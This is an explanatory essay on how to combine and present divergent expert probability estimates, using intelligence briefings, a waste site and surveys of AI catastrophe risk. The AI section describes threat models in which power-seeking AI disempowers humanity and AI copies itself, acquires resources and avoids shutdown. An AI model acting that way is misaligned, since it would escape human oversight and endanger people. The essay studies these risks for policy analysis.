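Friedman and Zeckhauser calculate that if the president found 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally plausible, he should have averaged them to 69%. They think he gave the low estimates too much influence, perhaps because people tend to default to 50/50 when a question is complicated. The 40% estimate also deserved less weight than the others, because it came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. The other three average 78%.

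The choice of pooling rule matters little here. The median of the same four figures is 70%, their geometric mean is 65%, and pooling their odds gives 75%. The rules' results differ by a factor of ten or more only when some estimates are tiny. The president's difficulty was knowing how to treat the disagreement at all.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would have had the analysts settle their disagreement among themselves. The analysts would first make sure that everyone had seen the same evidence. Each would then estimate the probability, and the group, or one member who did no other analysis, would judge how credible each estimate was. The president would have received a single probability and a statement of how much it might shift, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call its responsiveness.

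They illustrate responsiveness with briefings that all start from 70%. In one, the analysts have no way left to gather information, and in a month their estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, ongoing collection has a 35% chance of proving within a month that bin Laden is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50% chance of changing nothing. Waiting has little value in the first case but could have a great deal in the second, though it would also give bin Laden more time to notice the surveillance. By all accounts, nobody told the president which situation he was in, although he needed to know.

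They limit the single figure to yes-or-no questions. If analysts disagree about how many nuclear weapons a country has, they should report each possible number with its probability, because an average would hide the outcomes that matter.

In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay interprets Obama as recognizing that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not as saying that the probability was 0.5. Kay may well be right about what Obama meant, but a leader willing to order a raid at 50% might refuse at 5%, so he still needs to know the rough probability.

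A lone "69%" would also have left out why the advisers disagreed. Morell told the president that access to different intelligence didn't explain the disagreement, and that he thought past experience had more to do with it. He had been through the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons nine years earlier and had become wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. A president might reasonably want to know that one adviser's caution came from that experience, because he could then judge how similar the two cases were. The best briefing would probably have opened with the combined figure, followed by one sentence on why the estimates ran from 40% to 95% and another on what a further month might reveal. Bin Laden turned out to be there, but that is little evidence of whose figure was best, since all of these estimates allowed for it.

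### Reporting why experts disagree

Friedman and Zeckhauser trace disagreements among analysts to differences in their prior assumptions, information and techniques. Experts can also interpret the question differently. The table shows how the main causes apply to the waste site.

| Cause | Example at the waste site | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One expert counts any trace in the aquifer as a leak, another only a breach of the drinking-water limit | Rewording the question and asking again |
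| Evidence | One expert has seen unpublished well records | Sharing the records before anyone answers |
| Models | Some experts think the clay under the site is unbroken, others that it has fractures | Drilling boreholes |
| Starting assumptions | One expert begins from the record of old, unlined sites, another from modern ones | Often nothing soon, though analysts can show the result from each starting point |

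Differences in definition are the easiest to remove, so analysts should look for them first. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports an elicitation on two flame retardants in which the experts warned that people might have interpreted or misunderstood the questions differently. They also differed on what counted as a policy action. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question and a record of the experts' reasoning in every method of elicitation. If the expert who said 50% had been counting any trace, and changed his answer to 5% once he understood the question, the arithmetic mean would drop from 12.2% to 3.2% and the official would no longer buy the liner.

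Some disagreement also comes from careless first answers. Morgan gives the example of asking a colleague the longest it could take him to drive to the airport in normal traffic. The colleague says 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers an hour-long trip that made him miss a flight, and raises his answer to 65 minutes. Interviewers should press experts about the extremes in this way and ask for the best estimate last, because people who give a best estimate first tend to stay too close to it.

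When experts hold different evidence, the average of their estimates can be badly wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a state will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the state is secretly importing arms and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Every pooling rule gives a figure between 30% and 40%, but each analyst has seen only one of the two warning signs. If the signs are independent apart from their link to an attack, someone who knew both should put the chance at about 84%. The remedy is to have the analysts share their evidence and then ask them for new estimates.

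Experts with the same evidence can still weigh it differently. When Morgan interviews experts, he often brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer seems to contradict a published result. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the result and changes the answer. More often the expert already knows the result but discounts it because he distrusts how the group that published it calibrates its instruments. That reason is useful to an official because someone could check the instruments.

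To find which disagreements matter, Morgan has experts sort cards that each name one factor, first by how strongly the factor affects the quantity and then by how much it contributes to the uncertainty. The second ranking is like the chart of sources that former EPA officials found useful, and it shows where research would help. When experts disagree about the underlying science, they can also give a probability to each competing model, as John Evans and colleagues had them do for the ways low doses of formaldehyde might cause cancer.

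Suppose the five experts on the waste site agree on definitions and share all their evidence, and their answers stay the same because they disagree about the clay. An analyst could then write:

"Five specialists put the chance of a leak within fifty years at between 0.01% and 50%. The three who think the clay is unbroken say 1% or less, and the two who think it is fractured say 10% and 50%. Boreholes could show within six months whether the clay is fractured. The $5 million liner is worth buying only if it is."

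The official can now consider drilling to check the clay before she buys the liner, an option she would not have seen from any of the four averages. The average estimate is 0.37% among the experts who think the clay is unbroken and 30% among the others. If she gives the fractured view a 40% chance, matching its share of the panel, buying the $5 million liner is worthwhile without drilling. If she drills first and buys the liner only if the clay is fractured, her average cost, including possible leaks, is about $2.2 million plus the price of drilling. Drilling is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about $2.8 million.

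Keith would object to treating two experts out of five as a 40% chance. But even if the decision maker gives the fractured view only a 10% chance, drilling is still worth about $2.5 million, and it is worth at least that much for any chance between 10% and 40%, so she can order the boreholes without deciding how to weigh the experts.

This assumes that the boreholes would give a clear answer and that the experts would accept it. The analyst can check beforehand by asking each expert what result would change their estimate, and by how much. If the two who expect fractures reply that a few boreholes without fractures would prove nothing, the official should hear that before she pays for the drilling.

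## How far apart estimates of AI catastrophe are, and why

People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe (human extinction or mass death caused by AI systems) disagree by larger factors than the five specialists on the waste site did. The city could settle the specialists' disagreement by drilling into the clay, but the AI estimates concern systems that nobody has built yet. Some expect people to lose control of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Others worry more that someone will use AI to design a virus. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*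 (2026).

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven well-known people's estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, puts it below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%. The list comes from secondary sources, and the people on it did not all mean the same thing by "doom", so the gap of four orders of magnitude only partly reflects disagreement about the risk. Surveys that ask many people the same question are a better place to start.

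### The main estimates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The main risk question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In 2023 the median was 5%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Richard Hanania, gives the 25th and 75th percentiles of the latest answers as 1% and 25%.

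In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert said 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a late 2025 study in which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* gives the answers of 50 Nordic researchers and experts to a question from the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

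Older work still shapes the debate. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI systems that seek power, and reviewers added their own estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated long-term risks. It then brought together 11 forecasters who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical for a study it published in 2024.

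| Who answered | When asked | Event | By when | Central figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Middle half from 1% to 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Fivefold between scenarios |
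| MIT: 272 specialists in AI risk | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from a single risk | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | All 24 risks above 5% |
| Omni: 50 Nordic researchers and experts | 2026 | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of control over the future | 2050 | – | From "low" to 60–80% |
| Forecasting tournament: 169 people | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3% among AI experts, 0.38% among superforecasters | Eightfold between groups |
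| Paired study: 22 forecasters | 2023 | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Median 20% among the worried, 0.12% among the sceptical | About 170-fold between groups |
| Carlsmith and his reviewers | 2021 | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity | 2070 | Carlsmith 5%, later over 10% | Reviewers from 0.00002% to over 77% |

No two rows of the table cover the same event over the same period. If an official sorted the table by its central figures, the order would reflect differences between the questions as well as differences of opinion.

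### Different events and different dates

Estimates depend heavily on which event is being estimated. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For the event that kills over 10% of the population, more than 800 million people today, the same panel's median by 2050 was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

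The MIT study counts a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody dies, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance by 2030 of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions". A reader who compared this with the institute's figures for 2030 (0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid) would conclude that experts disagree by a factor of 20 to 250. Much of that gap could come from the MIT study's lower threshold for catastrophe.

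"Disempowerment" also widens the event, because a future in which everyone survives but machines hold all the power would count. Headlines often omit this part of the question, as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* did when reporting the 2023 median.

The period an estimate covers is just as easy to misreport. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making its systems follow human values, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but the summary gives the period as "this decade", which shortens it from ten years to about three. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 3% over three.

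*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two other figures alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His estimate of the overall risk may be far below 70% if he expects governments to act, so his figure can't be compared directly with the others.

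Low estimates can depend on the same unstated condition. A reader who replied to Hanania suggested that some optimists are probably counting on governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, an official would be wrong to treat their low estimates as a reason not to regulate, because those estimates assume regulation.

In the 2024 paired study, broadening the event and lengthening the period almost closed a 170-fold gap between the sceptics' and the worried group's estimates. The same 22 people estimated the chance that AI would have severe negative effects within a thousand years, including major declines in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The gap shrank partly because both groups were now close to the middle of the scale, where large ratios are impossible.

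### What the wording does

In 2023, AI Impacts put four versions of its extinction question to different respondents. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025 to defend the survey's methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version.

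The version of the question with the higher median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Any such disaster would also count under the general question, which asked about "future AI advances", so the narrower event can't be more probable. Naming a cause presumably made the disaster easier to imagine. The twofold difference is small compared with the spread between individuals, but it is as large as the rise in the median between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which newspapers reported as growing alarm. That rise is better evidence than it might seem, because Portfolio compares answers to the same question.

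Adding a time limit changed the estimates less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% with no limit, and the mean was 14.4% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey* thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away. Some of the gap between the means is probably chance, since different people answered the two versions.

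The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed American college graduates alongside its tournament. People who answered in percentages gave a median chance of extinction of a few percent. Others, who saw the odds of some rare events, such as a fatal lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median below one in ten million. Most people have little practice with very small probabilities, and someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. Experts have more practice, but a researcher who answered 1% or 5% in the AI Impacts survey may not have thought carefully about whether 0.1% was a better answer.

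Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive are just as sensitive, and estimates of catastrophe by 2100 depend on them. In the 2024 survey, researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two conditions sound nearly equivalent, and Portfolio says the survey's authors don't know why the answers are 56 years apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also found a gap, with 45 years for the first wording and 122 for the second. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that people who estimate the probability for a given year produce different forecasts from people who estimate the year for a given probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that even with the same answers, the headline date depends on which curve the analyst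 fits to each reply and how the analyst pools the curves.

Readers sometimes mistake a figure for a probability that nobody gave. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid-progress scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a probability, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated it as a "23% chance". Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the panel had not estimated any probability, and the institute changed its text.

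The 2026 panel's 23% is the share of colleagues that panelists expected to call progress rapid, so it can't be used as the chance of rapid progress. A panelist could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Treating 23% as that chance and everything else as slow progress would give a single figure of 3.8% by 2100 (0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%), which would look like the panel's own estimate although no panelist had made it.

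Some reports of these surveys also confuse statistical terms. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 2023 median of 5% the mean, but the actual mean was more than three times as high. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* took the 5% median of the 2016 survey to mean that 5% of experts predicted a disaster.

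### Who agreed to answer

AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% of 1,489 people, about 760 researchers, gave at least a 10% chance. Without any assumption about the people who didn't reply, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4% to 96%, a range nearly as uninformative as the one in Manski's death penalty example.

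People usually assume that researchers who didn't reply to a survey think like those who did. One reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, doubted this because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. People who share his view would lower the average if they answered.

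Other gaps in the survey could push its estimate the other way. AI Impacts thinks it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to compile its list. Some of the highest public estimates come from people at those companies, though they are a selected group too. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the main laboratories. It concedes that it found them through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are overrepresented (SMARTmania gives the details in its Czech report). One of the twelve, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

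Who is asked has a large effect on the estimates wherever researchers have been able to check. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, three times the researchers' mean. The study attributes the difference mainly to who came, but also to changes in the question and two years of AI progress. In a 2012–14 survey, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20%, while technical researchers put it at about 7%. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people, answers differed by respondents' employer.

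Those who are worried may still be right. People who think a risk is serious tend to work on it, and they may also know the most about it. But an analyst can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of self-selection by counting how many experts hold each view, a point Keith also made about expert panels.

People can also worry about a risk without ranking it first. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry mainly about fraud.

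Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey question. Kauk warns that their answers probably repeat training data, including the published surveys. If a chatbot gives an official the same 10% figure, its answer is therefore probably not independent evidence.

### What the forecasters really disagree about

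Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is the easiest place to see the substance of the disagreement. He broke the catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- by 2070, people can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build them (80%);
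- it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%);
- some of these systems do over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power (65%);
- the problem grows until humanity permanently loses its power (40%);
- that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith wrote in 2022 that he had raised his overall figure to over 10%.

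Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates more than six orders of magnitude apart. Ordinary differences of opinion can build up to large gaps. Someone who gives each of the six steps a 40% chance gets 0.4% overall, while someone who gives each step 90% gets 53%. They differ by a little over a factor of two on each step, but by a factor of 130 on the answer. The reviewer with the lowest estimate needed much stronger doubts than that. As with the chemical plant, the steps also share causes. If the companies are careless, several of the later steps become more likely together, and Carlsmith's conditional probabilities have to allow for that.

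Written explanations from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel suggest that estimates differ mostly because of the later steps. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to impose protections before anything could kill 10% of the population. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think governments would get no such chance. They argue that a system much more capable than people would not keep the goals its designers specified, and that engineers can't inspect the plans of a system they trained rather than designed by hand.

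The panel also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that it was hard to imagine a disaster without it. Others treated nuclear war or a natural pandemic as separate risks. The second group would attribute less of the danger to AI even if both groups expected the same number of disasters.

Omni reports that Nordic researchers disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%, others said the risk was low and the evidence for catastrophe very weak, and a third group said that far too little is known to estimate it. A survey that reports only a median leaves out the third group's view.

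### The attempt to close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested whether worried and sceptical forecasters disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments. If so, discussion should bring them together. The study involved the 22 forecasters in the table. The worried group were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, discussing and looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

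Discussion hardly changed the estimates. The worried group's median ended at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. One of the best questions the participants found was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would find evidence that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such evidence would worry the sceptics and its absence would reassure the others, but the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

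The institute concluded that most of the disagreement came from differences in general outlook and in expectations about the longer run, such as how hard it would be to control very capable systems. Sceptics tended to start from how rarely the world changes drastically, and worried participants from the danger of building something more intelligent than its makers. The study had only 22 participants, so it can't show how common these outlooks are, and two other groups might have found a better question. The result is still discouraging for an official who hopes that a few more years of evidence will bring the experts into agreement. By contrast, the boreholes at the waste site were worth paying for because both sides would have accepted the result and changed their estimates substantially.

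### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that officials should set such estimates aside. They start from the premise that when a state restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they could accept without sharing its beliefs. They argue that a probability can be such a reason only if the forecaster can justify it, and they consider three ways to do that.

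Forecasters can't estimate the risk from AI by counting similar cases, as insurers do with car crashes, because nobody has a set of such cases. Human-caused animal extinctions and the industrial revolution both resemble AI in some respects, but they lead to very different estimates, and nobody can say which comparison to use.

Without past cases to count, forecasters might rely on a theory instead. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a giant asteroid strike, although no person has seen one, because they understand how often asteroids of each size arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory of AI catastrophe, and they regard calculations such as Carlsmith's as multiplying guesses. This is a fair criticism of his final estimate of 5%, but his breakdown of the risk into steps is still useful because it shows an official which step two experts disagree about.

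That leaves personal judgment, which they give several reasons to distrust here. Experts and superforecasters remain far apart after long discussion. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions that didn't involve tiny probabilities. Nobody can check whether that skill carries over, because mistakes about rare events barely affect forecasting scores, as with the rounded forecasts earlier. Telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by counting outcomes would take several hundred comparable events. They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high, since people overstate small probabilities and the field attracts people who are worried.

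*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and are worth having even if the risk is negligible. It puts resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, ahead of measures designed around one predicted disaster.

The argument weakens the case for presenting a single figure as a measurement more than it weakens the case for telling officials what specialists believe. The 2023 AI Impacts survey says that experts' predictions are no "reliable guide to objective truth" but can provide "one important piece of the puzzle". *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability, but it still supports using subjective ones in policy because some of the people giving high figures build the systems.

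If analysts withhold the figures, an official deciding whether to license powerful AI systems will form her view of the danger from headlines. In September 2026 Politico polled 2,100 American adults. According to Kommersant, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Nobody knows what probabilities these people had in mind. Even EPA's science advisers could not agree on what "likely" meant, so dropping the numbers would hide the disagreement without reducing it.

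Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation also requires a range, because nobody can tell whether a policy makes sense across the plausible estimates without some idea of what they are. On this reading, they and their critics disagree less about whether officials should see numbers than about whether any number should decide policy.

One reader who replied to Hanania thought the differences matter little in practice, because a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response. A rough calculation supports this up to a point. At the $12 million per death avoided that EPA has recently used, eight billion lives are worth about $96 quadrillion. A $10 billion safety programme that reduced the risk by one hundredth of its size would therefore pay for itself at any risk above about 0.001%. The sceptics' 0.12% is over a hundred times that, so both camps in the paired study should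 support the programme, but Carlsmith's lowest reviewer should not, because that reviewer's estimate is below the threshold.

The calculation also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor are uneasy. With $96 quadrillion at stake, almost any guess will justify almost any programme, and the "one hundredth" is as much a guess as the risk. If the programme did nothing, or sped up dangerous research, no estimate of extinction risk would justify it. A restriction with large costs of its own, such as halting AI development for years, is a harder case, because people who think the technology would save many lives can count an enormous loss against it.

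### How the forecasters have done so far

The long-range questions can't be scored for decades, but some of the 2022 tournament's short-range questions have resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2025. Both the superforecasters and the AI experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced in July 2025 that their systems had done so. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and the experts 24.6%.

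The more sceptical group was further off on the short-range questions, which counts somewhat against the lower estimates. But there were only four questions, all about the speed of progress, and the errors were probably related, because a forecaster who expects slow progress will miss on all four. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to people's estimates of long-range risk, so an official can't use it to decide whose extinction estimate to believe.

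Expecting faster progress would not close the gap between the two camps in the paired study, whose estimates were a factor of 170 apart. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate for 2050 and 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and for 2030 it was about twelve times as high. A fivefold increase would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.6%, still far below the other camp's 20%.

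The newer panel is building a record that outsiders can check, which is why a Bloomberg article, in the Greek version on Insider.gr, calls it the best attempt available while conceding that nobody knows the answer. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. METR, which measures these times, added a preview of a new Anthropic model to its benchmark on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so some panelists may have known more than others when they answered.

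Policy questions are harder to score. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that the suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

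## Presenting the AI estimates to a policymaker

A minister who wants to know how dangerous AI might be is unlikely to read the forecasting studies. She or her staff will more probably read a summary that governments commissioned. The two main international summaries of 2026 describe the chance of losing control of AI in words, although they use figures for other uncertain matters. Britain's register of national risks gives probabilities, but for emergencies such as pandemics.

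### What official documents give her now

The more detailed of the two summaries originated in a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. The report gives no probability, range or level of confidence for it. "Varies greatly" could mean from 5% to 20% or from 0.01% to 50%, and a minister might act differently in the two cases.

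They are more helpful about why experts disagree, which they trace to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. A minister has some influence over deployment, because she can restrict which AI systems get access to power grids or cloud computing even if she doesn't know how they would behave there.

Agreeing on a probability would have been hard, because the senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that officials should set estimates of that risk aside. But the authors could have reported other people's estimates without agreeing on one themselves, as they did for another question. A pilot study asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median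 was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A minister can learn from this that the groups' medians differ by a factor of two and a half, and that she should worry more if AI outperforms researchers on such projects.

Bengio and colleagues also describe four paths that AI could take by 2030, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stalled progress to systems that match people at cognitive work. Each has a historical comparison, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960. All four are described as "plausible", but none has a probability. Some lay readers treat every value in an unexplained range as equally likely, so a minister could easily assume the same of the four paths.

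The other summary comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, primarily for governments, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. In the executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also led the first summary, said that science could not guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. His statement would be true whether the chance of such harm were 0.01% or 50%.

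The panel handles economic forecasts differently. It reports conservative estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, and intermediate estimates that it will raise output by 5% to 7%. It also cites a large elicitation in which the median forecast for American productivity growth from AI was about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. According to a footnote, most of the disagreement was within the scenarios, so the experts disagreed more about how labour markets would absorb AI than about how fast it would advance. An economics minister therefore gets a range, a central forecast, the condition that would change that forecast and the main source of disagreement.

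The panel lists seven examples of areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. The list includes how far AI could help someone create a pandemic, but not loss of control. The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No single probability of catastrophe could meet that requirement, but a sentence such as "groups of forecasters have put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%" might, because people who distrust the estimates can still agree that forecasters made them. The panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

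The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government gives a pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would include loss of control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis answered that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 register had referred to AI as a chronic risk. The government covers 26 chronic risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). The 2026 register added seven risks, and Defence Online (2026) describes AI in that context as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common.

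A minister who wants to compare the risk of losing control of AI with the risk of a pandemic has to start with two documents, because the risk register doesn't include loss of control. Adding it would not be enough to make them comparable. The top of the register's likelihood band for a pandemic is five times the bottom, and the forecasting studies' estimates of extinction risk from AI would span more than three bands of that width.

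### An average, a bare range or a word

How much the choice of format matters is easiest to see with one set of estimates. These four medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and its 2023 paired study of worried and sceptical forecasters:

| Group | Median chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 11 sceptical forecasters, mostly superforecasters | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% |
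| AI experts in the tournament | 3% |
| 11 worried forecasters, all specialists | 20% |

The tournament asked about human extinction caused by AI, while the paired study's question also covered a collapse from which humanity could not recover. The institute has newer figures, but these two sets come closest to showing how groups with different outlooks answer the same question. The studies relevant to the formats below asked people about pollution, climate, insurance or intelligence, so how a minister would interpret AI figures has to be inferred from them.

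An adviser who wants one figure could report the arithmetic mean of the four medians, 5.9%. The minister would probably conclude that experts put the chance at about one in seventeen, but no group's median is close to that. The eleven worried forecasters account for 85% of the mean, and the mean of the other three medians is 1.2%. An adviser who used the geometric mean of all four medians instead would report 1.3%, less than a quarter as much.

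Friedman and Zeckhauser's defence of averaging applies when the reader finds the sources equally credible. Here the number of groups on each side depends on how the institute designed its studies. If it had recruited a second group of worried forecasters, the mean would have risen to 8.7% without anyone learning anything new about AI.

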